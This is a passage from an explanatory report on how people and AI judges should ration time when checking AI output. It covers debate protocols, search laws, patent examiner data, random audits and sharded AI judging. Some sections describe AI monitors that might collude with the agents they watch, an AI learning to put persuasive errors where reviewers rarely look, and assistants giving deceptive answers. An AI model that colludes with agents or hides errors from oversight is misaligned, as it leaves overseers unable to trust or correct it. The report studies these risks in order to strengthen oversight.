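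A simplified single round shows why this helps. Suppose Alice's claim needs four subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 75% is too low. If it turns out to be true, she gains 0.25 points (1 minus 0.75). If it is false, she loses 0.75. She gains three times in four and loses once in four, so her average gain is zero. If all four subclaims were true, she would gain 0.25 points every time. The scoring therefore separates the honest argument from the obfuscated one, even though Bob cannot find the flaw.

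In the full protocol, Alice also earns points for spotting contradictions between Bob's estimates in consecutive rounds. The points at stake grow with each round, so exposing Bob near the end can outweigh earlier losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low score with computing power not too far above hers. The computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. Going from two to four multiplies its main term by 128.

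An honest Alice needs an argument that does not depend too delicately on any one part. With 100 necessary subclaims, Bob could deny the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, and Alice would gain only 0.01 points by correcting one. The theorem therefore requires *stability*. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most *ε*, the conclusion's is at most *ρε*.

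Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of judging whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then means at most a 4% chance that the majority is wrong, however many studies there are. For a proof with 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step guarantees nothing about the proof. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

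If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the protocol cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Even then, Alice must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, which rules out some conclusions that an AI system reached by intuition.

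The guarantee also concerns training more than individual verdicts, because the points reward Alice for being right on average, and a judge cannot tell from them whether a particular answer is correct. A useful training signal may take a number of debates proportional to *ρ*^*d*, where *d* is the number of rounds. With *ρ* at 4 and five rounds, *ρ*^*d* is 1,024. Even with only one human judgement per debate, the work can add up to weeks if each judgement takes several minutes.

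Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how well the protocol would work with real language models. They also have no solution yet for mistakes that people make consistently. The final round treats the human's answer as correct, so if people reliably misjudge a certain kind of claim, Alice would earn points for steering debates towards claims of that kind.

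## How should a judge's time grow with the difficulty of the task?

An ideal debate can keep the number of checks small, but the judge still has to decide how long to spend on each one. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on using AI in research, argues that evaluation time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how much the researcher knows and what would happen if the work were wrong. The length of the AI's output is a poor guide, since a ten-line proof might take a week to check and a list of a thousand postcodes might take a minute with the right software.

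A judgement can be hard because useful evidence arrives slowly, because the work contains more errors or better hidden ones, or because the judge lacks knowledge that more time won't supply. Judges can justify spending much more time when evidence arrives more slowly, up to a point. They should usually spend a little more when errors are more frequent, and perhaps less when they lack the knowledge they need.

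### When evidence arrives slowly

In the diffusion model, accuracy depends only on *av*/*s*², where *a* is the bound, *v* the evidence rate and *s* the strength of the noise. If *v* halves, the judge has to double *a* to stay equally accurate. The accumulated evidence then has to reach a bound twice as far away at half the speed, so the decision takes four times as long.

The formulas give the same result. If *K* is the value of *av*/*s*² that produces the desired accuracy, then *a* = *Ks*²/*v*, and the mean decision time becomes

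mean decision time = (*s*²/*v*²) × *K* tanh(*K*)

*K* is constant for a given target accuracy, so the time needed is proportional to 1/*v*². A judge with *s* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 reaches 88% accuracy in about 3 minutes. Reaching the same accuracy takes 12 minutes at *v* = 0.25 and 49 minutes at *v* = 0.125.

This inverse-square rule assumes that the noise stays the same when the evidence rate falls. That assumption would fit an argument full of plausible but inconclusive points that each push the judge one way or the other. Obvious padding is less harmful, because a judge who ignores it loses time but takes in no extra noise. Doubling an argument's length with such padding would only double the time needed.

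Keeping accuracy constant may also take more time than it saves. Suppose a wrong verdict loses someone an hour. The table compares the time a judge needs for 88% accuracy with the time that minimises the total of the judge's minutes and the average minutes lost to wrong verdicts.

| Evidence rate *v* | Time for 88% accuracy | Time with the lowest total cost | Accuracy at the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
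| 0.5 | 3.0 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 96% |
| 0.25 | 12.2 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 82% |
| 0.125 | 48.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 61% |

The judge should spend about two minutes more when the evidence rate first halves, but less than half as long when it halves again. After the second halving, reaching 88% accuracy would take 49 minutes and avoid only 23 minutes' worth of mistakes compared with guessing.

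*A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* (Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with moving dots. Participants could make as many decisions as they liked in each fixed-length block. In the diffusion model, they earn the most reward by spending little time on very easy decisions, more on moderately hard ones, and almost none on those where they can barely beat chance.

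It is less clear whether people follow this strategy. When Goldfarb and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to participants' choices, people appeared least cautious on the hardest tasks. A rival model fitted to the same choices implied they were more cautious on those tasks.

### Searching for an error

A judge reviewing a program or a report may be looking for one wrong line, not weighing evidence for two answers. B. O. Koopman described a simple law for searches of this kind in a 1946 report for the US Navy. If a search takes *V* minutes, and finding an error that is present takes *k* minutes on average, then

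chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−*V*/*k*)

The law assumes the same chance of success in every minute, as in the earlier example of readers looking for one decisive sentence. If *k* is 5, the judge finds 86% of errors within 10 minutes and 95% within 15. The formula has the same shape as the speed-accuracy curve, with 1/*k* as the evidence rate.

Andrews (1991) used a more general version for pilots looking for other aircraft, where the chance of spotting one changes as it approaches. A code reviewer's chance of finding a bug might similarly rise as they understand the program better, or fall once they have checked the most likely places.

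Researchers have long used such laws to decide how fast factory inspectors should work. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) balanced the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's law to people checking AI drafts.

Lijo's model assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, with probability *q*. If the judge finds the error, repairing it takes *R* minutes. If the judge misses it, someone later loses *c* minutes. The judge chooses a checking time *V* in advance to minimise

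*V* + *q* × (chance of finding × *R* + chance of missing × *c*)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After *V* minutes, the next one has a chance of about (*q*/*k*) exp(−*V*/*k*) of finding an error, and each find saves *c* − *R* minutes. The judge should stop when the product of these falls to 1, which happens at

best checking time = *k* ln(*q*(*c* − *R*)/*k*)

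If the formula gives a negative number, the judge should not check. Otherwise, the escape rate at the best checking time is *k*/(*c* − *R*).

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours.

| Average time to find an error (*k*) | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
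| 10 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 83% | 1.7% |
| 22 minutes | 21.7 minutes | 63% | 3.7% |
| 40 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 32% | 6.8% |
| 59 minutes | 0 minutes | 0% | 10% |

The best checking time is longest when *k* is about 22 minutes and falls to zero when *k* reaches 59 minutes. One draft in ten has an error, and catching it saves 590 minutes, so even a perfect check that took no time would save only 59 minutes per draft on average. When *k* is 59, the first minute of checking saves about one minute and every later minute saves less, so checking takes more time than it saves.

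Under these assumptions, the hardest checks are not worth making, and one draft in ten goes out with an error. If a missed error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, a judge with *k* = 59 should check for about 137 minutes, and the escape rate would be about 1%.

A protocol that makes errors easier to find can also increase the time a judge should spend, because it can make checking worthwhile when it wasn't before. If a critique or a debate reduced *k* from 59 to 10 minutes, the judge should spend 17.8 minutes checking, and the escape rate would fall from 10% to 1.7%.

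The model leaves out the option of rejecting a draft that nobody has time to check. That option matters most in AI safety, where a missed error may do enormous harm that is hard to express in minutes. The best checking time depends heavily on *c*, which Lijo does not estimate.

### When errors are more common

If each error stays equally easy to find, a higher error rate adds little to the best checking time. With *k* at 5 minutes and the same costs as before, the judge should spend 8.9 minutes when 5% of drafts contain an error and 20.4 minutes when 50% do. Once checking is worthwhile, each tenfold rise in the error rate adds 2.3*k* minutes, or 11.5 minutes here.

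The escape rate stays at 0.85% in both cases, because the judge checks just enough to offset the extra errors. A more accurate AI therefore saves the judge time without reducing the errors that get through, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and the judge stops checking.

The share of errors this judge catches also falls as errors become rarer, from 92% when one draft in ten has an error to 15% when one in a hundred does. People searching images similarly miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), although in the model the judge misses more because it deliberately saves time.

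These exact results depend on Koopman's law. When Lijo tried detection curves of other shapes, the best checking time no longer rose with the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate no longer stayed constant.

AI error rates tend to rise slowly as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI outputs for tasks from their own occupations and judged 60% good enough to use without editing. On the fitted curve, a 60% success rate falls to about 53% when a task takes a person ten times as long. With *k* at 5 minutes, this rise in the error rate from 40% to 47% would add less than a minute to the best checking time. Longer tasks would need much more checking mainly if their errors took longer to find.

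Radiologists adjust how long they search according to how often they expect to find an abnormality. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* (Fanshawe, 2015) reanalysed two studies by Reed and colleagues. In each, 22 experienced radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of which were normal. Reed and colleagues told them that 30%, 50% or 73% of the images showed an abnormality.

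| Stated share with an abnormality | Time per normal image, one study | Time per normal image, other study |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| 50% | 14.9 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| 73% | 17.1 seconds | 18.3 seconds |

The time rose less steeply at the higher rates, as a logarithm would, but three points are too few to confirm a particular law.

Fanshawe explains the times with a different model, in which the radiologist never looks at the same place twice. Suppose an image has a 50% chance of containing one abnormality. If the first half of the image is clear, the chance falls to 33%. If the second half is also clear, it falls to zero. The second half of a clear search therefore lowers the chance more than the first. Under Koopman's law, by contrast, even a long search never brings certainty.

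On this model, the radiologists stopped when the chance of an abnormality fell to just under 20%. They would have covered about half of each normal image when they expected 30% to be abnormal, and over 90% when they expected 73%. However, a shorter search may also be less careful. *No stone unturned* describes research in which people spent less time examining each object when targets were rare.

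### Trusting the AI too much

All these calculations require the judge to know roughly how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the judge believes that only 1% do. With *k* at 5 minutes, the judge would check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and the escape rate would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%. The judge would save about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but later lose 46 minutes to the additional missed errors, for an average net loss of about 34 minutes.

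A judge who made the opposite mistake and believed every draft contained an error would lose only 7 minutes. If the judge is unsure how often the AI is wrong, it is safer to overestimate.

Lijo tested how false beliefs affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer received briefs with three financial figures for each of three companies. In some briefs, Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one, such as the number for an earlier period. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking all nine figures took nine lookups.

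The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more at higher rates, as the model predicts. But it almost never checked only part of a brief, making either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in all of them.

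The reviewer lost a little by always checking everything or nothing. That policy would make sense if every lookup were equally likely to reveal the error, because then either all the lookups would be worth the time or none would. But when Lijo allowed only one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the errors and picked the incorrect figure about twice as often as a random choice would. At an error rate of 5%, one lookup would have saved about four minutes per brief compared with a full check.

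Human inspectors can be similarly rigid. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* (2001), ten people searched for possible defects and then decided whether each one was real. They stopped after a whole number of scans and often used simple rules, such as always stopping after one scan.

Lijo then gave the AI reviewer 40 briefs, 30% of which contained an error, but told it in the instructions that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. It missed nine of the 12 errors, an escape rate of 22.5% across all 40 briefs. When told the true rate for the same briefs, it missed none. Under the stated time values, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

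The reviewer corrected every error whose line it looked up, so it missed errors only because it looked up fewer lines. In another version, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat claims about the AI's record as unverified, but this did not fix the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a small experiment on one model, and it cannot show how people would behave. The prompt stated the costs, so the reviewer was partly following instructions when it did the arithmetic, whereas human overseers seldom know the cost of a missed error. Lijo also inserted the errors, and could not test whether the reviewer caught natural ones equally well because the AI that drafted other briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts. Nine lookups always exposed the error, so the experiment could not test whether the escape rate stays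 constant when a search can never be complete.

An organisation can protect its reviewers from false assurances by measuring the error rate itself, but this takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, it would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. The drafts would all have to involve the same kind of work, since a good record on financial briefs is little evidence of accuracy on contracts.

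### When the judge lacks the knowledge

More time helps little if a judge sees an error but doesn't recognise it. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how large this problem can be. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts answered 34% of the questions correctly after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have yielded 25%. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%.

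The question writers chose questions that were hard to answer by searching online, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions. The non-experts might also have done better with several months to study the subject, but that would amount to training as experts, which no reviewer can do for each answer.

Medical research offers more direct evidence about whether taking longer improves accuracy. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), 117 hospital residents each diagnosed eight written cases. They spent an average of 129 seconds on cases they got wrong and 115 seconds on cases they got right. The residents chose how long to spend, so the difference may only mean that harder cases took longer and led to more errors.

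Experiments that changed how doctors worked avoid that problem. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, encouraging residents to slow down made them take longer but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Other trials of working more slowly also found no improvement.

The residents also didn't reliably know when they needed help. In Staal and colleagues' experiment, a resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. Residents wanted to consult other resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving extra help only to judges who ask for it would therefore miss many of the cases where they need it.

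Searching an image can fail in the same way. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation* notes that radiologists look directly at many abnormalities they never report, so even unlimited search time would not guarantee finding them.

Koopman's law can account for this problem with a ceiling on the share of errors the judge can recognise. Suppose a reviewer recognises only 60% of errors, however long they look. With *k* at 5 minutes and the earlier costs, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 9.8 minutes, because the search is less likely to succeed. The escape rate is then 4.8%, and unlimited time would lower it only to 4%. Helping the reviewer recognise 80% of errors would lower the rate to 2.8%.

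Unlike a longer deadline, a specialist who takes over the review could provide that help, as could a critic who explains the flaw in terms the reviewer can verify. An organisation could also require the AI to produce work that is easier to check, such as a proof that a computer can verify.

### How checking time grows with the length of a task

*GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, gives one measurement of how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Lijo notes that the benchmark's experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, while grading an output took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. If people spent that long reviewing every output, the whole process would be at most 3.7 times faster, even with an AI that worked instantly.

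A single average cannot show how review time changes as tasks get longer. If the 27% held for all tasks, review time would grow in proportion to task length, and a task that took a person 100 hours would need 27 hours of review.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that a judge's time grows in proportion to the difficulty of the task. Suppose an AI gets each step right 99% of the time. It would complete 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A person who wants each stretch of unchecked work to be at least 90% reliable has to check after every 10 steps, which means 10 checks for a 100-step task and 100 for a 1,000-step one.

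Data on how long people choose to take suggest slower growth. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compared how long people took to make content moderation decisions with how much reasoning six AI models produced on the same cases. When a model's reasoning was twice as long, people took about 6% to 21% longer, depending on the model. The length of an AI's reasoning is only a rough measure of difficulty, and people may spend less time on hard cases than they need to.

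In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people looked for information in short or long videos, and some had an AI assistant that gave deceptive answers. By the final round, on short videos, people with the deceptive assistant took 1.5% longer than people with no assistant, but on long videos they took 24.1% less time. The paper suggests that some participants became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. They may have checked a smaller share of the long videos, but the total times don't show how much time went to checking.

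If judges' time grows more slowly than the checking a task requires, their accuracy will fall on longer tasks. Testing this would require having judges check work of several lengths with known errors, and recording how long they take and which errors they miss.

The mathematical models differ greatly in how much extra work a harder task creates. The table shows the effect of making one source of difficulty ten times greater. The row on frequent errors uses the checking time with the lowest total cost, and the next two rows hold accuracy or the escape rate constant.

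| What changes | Judge's work before | Judge's work after |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise from 5% to 50% of drafts, with *k* at 5 minutes | 8.9 minutes | 20.4 minutes |
| *k* rises from 5 to 50 minutes, with 10% of drafts wrong and a 1% escape rate | 11.5 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Evidence arrives a tenth as fast, with 88% accuracy | 3 minutes | 305 minutes |
| The circuit in an ideal debate grows from 1 million to 10 million gates | 23 bits | 27 bits |

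The demand on the judge grows most slowly in an ideal debate because the debaters do the searching, although that demand is counted in bits, not time. Suppose a report becomes ten times longer, which would raise *k* from 5 to 50 minutes for a judge working alone. If a debate narrows the dispute to a passage where *k* is still 5, the judge can keep the escape rate at 1% in 11.5 minutes instead of 115. If the verdict depends on something in the passage that the judge can't evaluate, the debate spares the judge the search but doesn't help them decide.

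## How should limited review time be divided among many tasks?

A reviewer who should spend 12.3 minutes on each draft, as in the earlier example, can review 39 drafts in an eight-hour day. If 100 arrive, the reviewer can leave most unread, give each one less than five minutes, or check some much more carefully than others.

*Flow-by-Flow* writes this limit as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewing time each one needs and *C* is the total time the reviewers have. The 100 drafts need 1,230 minutes and the reviewer has 480, enough for 39% of the work. Hiring more people raises *C*, but the load may keep growing. If it grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' time postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The paper offers the constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated.

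At some AI companies, people already review almost none of the work done by AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites one company whose AI monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' activity. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. This implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most one in a million. Spending one minute on every transcript would take between 21,000 and 42,000 full-time staff.

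### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices have had to divide limited review time among many applications for decades, and their records show what happens when reviewers get less time for each one. In the United States, an examiner has an average of 19 hours per application to search earlier patents and publications and decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so the examiner must grant the patent unless they can state a reason to reject it.

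The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, so Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Their data covered nearly 9,000 examiners and more than a million applications. For each grade, the table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the increase in the share of applications granted across all fields, relative to the lowest grade shown.

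| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grants | Rise after allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 points | 3.3 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 points | 6.6 points |
| GS-13, with some authority to sign alone | 25.3 | 16.8 points | 8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 points | 10.3 points |

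Halving patent examiners' time was associated with 10 to 19 more grants per 100 applications. Examiners also seem to have searched less, since the share of cited documents they found themselves fell by two to five percentage points. Their rejections relied less often on obviousness, which takes the longest to establish because examiners usually have to combine several earlier documents.

The additional patents were probably worse than average. Many inventors also apply to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to win approval from both offices than those granted at GS-7, a drop of about 16%. Suppose grants rise from 60 to 70 per 100 applications while the share that both foreign offices would accept falls from 48% to 41%. The number that both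 would accept stays at about 29, so nearly all of the ten extra patents would have been rejected by at least one of them. This is only an illustration, because inventors who apply to all three offices are not typical.

Promotion cuts the time examiners get per application, but it also raises their pay and, at the last two steps in the table, lets them sign decisions without a supervisor. Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to think time matters most. Grants also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal reduction in supervision. Pay rises within a grade, which leave the hours unchanged, did not have the same effect. After the jump at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate fell by more than five points over the following years, which would be consistent with examiners gradually learning to work within the shorter time. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical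 field, so promoted examiners were probably not just getting better inventions. However, the data cannot rule out that supervisors informally relaxed their scrutiny at every promotion.

According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the same researchers later estimated that giving examiners more time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal costs alone.

Lack of time pushed the examiners towards granting because granting was the default. An overseer who approves an AI's work unless they find a fault is in the same position, and would probably let more errors through when rushed. If the overseer instead had to hold back any work they had not confirmed was good, lack of time would lead them to block more good work.

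### Where the next minute should go

When time is short, an equal share for every item is rarely the best use of it. The next minute should go wherever it is likeliest to find an error, weighted by the harm the error would do. Under Koopman's search law, after *V* minutes on an item, the value of one more is about

*h* × (*q*/*k*) × exp(−*V*/*k*)

where *h* is the harm an error would cause, and *q* and *k* mean the same as before. Each minute spent on an item lowers the value of the next, so the reviewer should start with the most valuable item and bring in another when the first has fallen to its level.

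Suppose a reviewer has 15 minutes for three drafts whose errors would be equally harmful.

| Draft | Chance of an error (*q*) | Average time to find it (*k*) | Equal split | Errors found | Best split | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.19 | 10.25 minutes | 0.26 |
| B | 10% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.06 | 4.75 minutes | 0.06 |
| C | 10% | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.02 | 0 minutes | 0 |
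| Total | | | 15 minutes | 0.27 | 15 minutes | 0.32 |

In the first minute on a task, the reviewer finds about 0.06 errors on average on A, 0.02 on B and 0.005 on C. The reviewer should spend the first 5.5 minutes on A alone, after which another minute on A would find no more errors than the first minute on B. The remaining time should be split equally between A and B. At the end, one more minute on either would find about 0.008 errors, still more than the first minute on C. The reviewer should start on C only if the budget exceeds about 19 minutes.

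This order can change if some errors are more harmful than others. If an error in C were three times as harmful as one in A or B, the best split would be about 8.0 minutes for A, 2.5 for B and 4.4 for C. The calculation assumes that the reviewer fixes the times in advance and that each draft has at most one error. A reviewer who found A's error after two minutes could spend the rest of A's time on the other drafts and do slightly better.

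The benefit a minute of review must bring to be worthwhile depends on what else is waiting, so a check worth doing on a quiet morning may not be worth doing in the afternoon rush. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer whose extra minutes on one draft delay every task behind it, and counts the burden of that delay in addition to the burden of checking. Under Koopman's law, doubling the benefit required of each minute would shorten every check with *k* = 5 by about 3.5 minutes, provided the check was originally longer than that.

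Finding an error is also of limited use if nobody can correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate an answer's review value by multiplying its risk, its potential harm and how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 43 of the errors in the queue ranked by risk, compared with about 102 in the queue ranked by review value.

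The second queue left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because Park and colleagues had rated those as harder to fix. It included almost every wrong number but none of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Their measure gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer that nobody can correct. An overseer who can reject an answer outright should care less about how easy it is to fix.

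### Checking some items at random

The best split for the three drafts gives C no review time. If every batch contains a draft like C, a reviewer who keeps to this split will never find out whether the estimated 10% error rate for such drafts is right, even though a true rate above about 15% would justify spending some of the 15 minutes on C. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) models this problem with an auditor who learns whether a decision was wrong only by reviewing it.

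An AI monitor that selects what people see can create the same blind spot on a much larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that monitors may share weaknesses with the agents they watch, or collude with them. People who reviewed only flagged transcripts would then learn very little about what the monitor misses.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a design that combines targeted and random review in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. An AI auditor screens every answer and sends the ones it flags to a judge. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with probability *ρ*, so every answer has some chance of being reviewed.

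Suppose the auditor passes 1,000 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and *ρ* is 5%. The judge will review about 50 of them and find one wrong answer on average, with a 36% chance of finding none. Random review at this rate catches only 5% of the errors the auditor missed, so it is a poor way to stop a particular harmful answer.

It is much better at measuring how many errors get through. After ten such batches, the judge would have reviewed about 500 unflagged answers and found about ten wrong ones. This would suggest that about 2% of the answers the auditor passes are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%. The judge could then correct the value of *q* used to divide the time. The estimate would not include errors that the judge cannot recognise.

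Random review can also discourage an AI system from learning to put errors where nobody looks. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, training gives the AI some extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer. Honesty pays if

chance of review × penalty for being caught > extra reward

Here the penalty is the difference in reward between an answer judged right and one judged wrong. If the extra reward is 1 point and the penalty is 10, the chance of review has to exceed 10%. If the judge recognises only half the wrong answers it reviews, the chance has to exceed 20%. A larger penalty would allow fewer reviews.

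However, the model's auditor also responds to rewards. Once the AI is nearly always honest, an auditor rewarded for catching errors gains little by looking for them and may check less carefully. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both sets of rewards during training. The argument for spot checks applies only to behaviour that training can change, so they would not prevent honest mistakes or deter a system that no longer learns from the auditor's verdicts.

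Most organisations would need both targeted and random checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether people still understand research that AI systems produce. Auditors would choose most of the work for its importance, its novelty or signs that no person had reviewed it, and some at random to track trends. Random checks alone are slow to reveal rare failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, auditors would need 29 random audits if 10% of the work would fail, and 149 if 2% would.

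A reviewer can sometimes check at random and catch only slightly fewer errors overall. In the three-draft example, the reviewer could take one minute per batch from drafts A and B combined and use the saved time for a 20-minute check of draft C in one batch out of 20, chosen at random. The reviewer would catch about 0.008 fewer errors per batch in A and B and about 0.003 more in C, but would also learn whether C is as safe as it looks.

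### How people ration their attention

People who work with AI already divide their attention unequally. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, for *Looks Fine to Me*. The users said that how they checked the AI's work depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use an AI's output directly for important work but readily accepted it for minor tasks. Another became less careful when rushing, even if this lowered the quality.

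In the allocation rule, stakes correspond to *h*, confidence in the AI to a low *q*, and available time to the total budget. Interest is not part of the rule, and a dull task can hide a serious error. Users did not list the time needed to find an error, which was the reason to skip draft C.

Users' confidence in the AI often came from earlier successes. One user checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. That makes sense if the early checks were thorough and the later tasks are similar. Otherwise, the user may be relying on an error rate that nobody is still measuring. Some users chose to check less, while others didn't notice they were doing so until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

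Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled study of 36 people in which a coding agent sometimes introduced a defect that caused a visible failure and sometimes one that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not expose the problem. Review time does little good if the reviewer does not use it to check for what could be wrong.

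Software developers use similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers skimmed an agent's output, relied on its plan as a guide to what it had done, and took passing tests as a sign that its code was correct. The study calls this satisficing a necessary adaptation rather than laziness. Tests can quickly find some errors, but tests that the agent wrote may miss the same cases as its code.

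Trying to check everything can be worse than checking selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points the AI had wrongly awarded because of its known weaknesses, checking borderline grades, or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

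The first two strategies select for a high *q* or high stakes. Choosing easy answers to review may also be sensible if their errors are quick to find, but it would systematically neglect the difficult ones. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of each approach but did not measure how many grading errors it caught.

### AI judges with many verdicts to give

AI judges can read far faster than people, so an organisation might use them to escape these limits. But giving one judge too many questions can lower its accuracy, even when it has plenty of computing time. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had AI models judge long pieces of work against lists of criteria that human experts had already applied. In some tests, one run of the model gave every verdict, while in others the researchers divided the criteria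 among several runs that each saw the whole piece of work.

To distinguish the effect of workload from that of effort, they also tested a single run with the combined budget of all the separate runs. The table shows agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Work | Judge | One run | One run with the combined budget | Criteria divided among runs |
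|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to replicate a research paper, 116 criteria | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |
| Legal documents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.612 | 0.628 | 0.655 |
| Reports of clinical trials, 22 questions each | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.416 |

A larger budget for a single run recovered little or none of the lost agreement. Dividing the work helped even with the same total budget and the same budget per verdict. When there were few criteria, a checklist that made the single judge quote evidence for each one worked as well as dividing them. On the replication task, dividing the criteria beat the checklist by 0.02 with 16 criteria and by 0.17 with 116.

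The point at which a judge becomes overloaded depends on the model and the task. Models stronger than Haiku answered the 22 clinical questions about equally well together or separately. A single run handled 64 software patches without losing accuracy when the judge could settle each question by reading one place directly. On a set of artificial arithmetic tasks, the budget was the constraint, and increasing it fixed the problem.

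Splitting the work as finely as possible is wasteful because each run must reread the material. In one comparison, judging 32 criteria at a time produced an agreement of 0.86, against 0.73 for one at a time, and used about one twenty-third as much input text. Akinwande and colleagues recommend choosing a group size that suits the judge's capacity. The experiments do not show that people would benefit in the same way. A person who takes a second batch of questions may still be tired from the first, whereas a new run of a model is unaffected by earlier runs.

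### Limiting what reviewers receive

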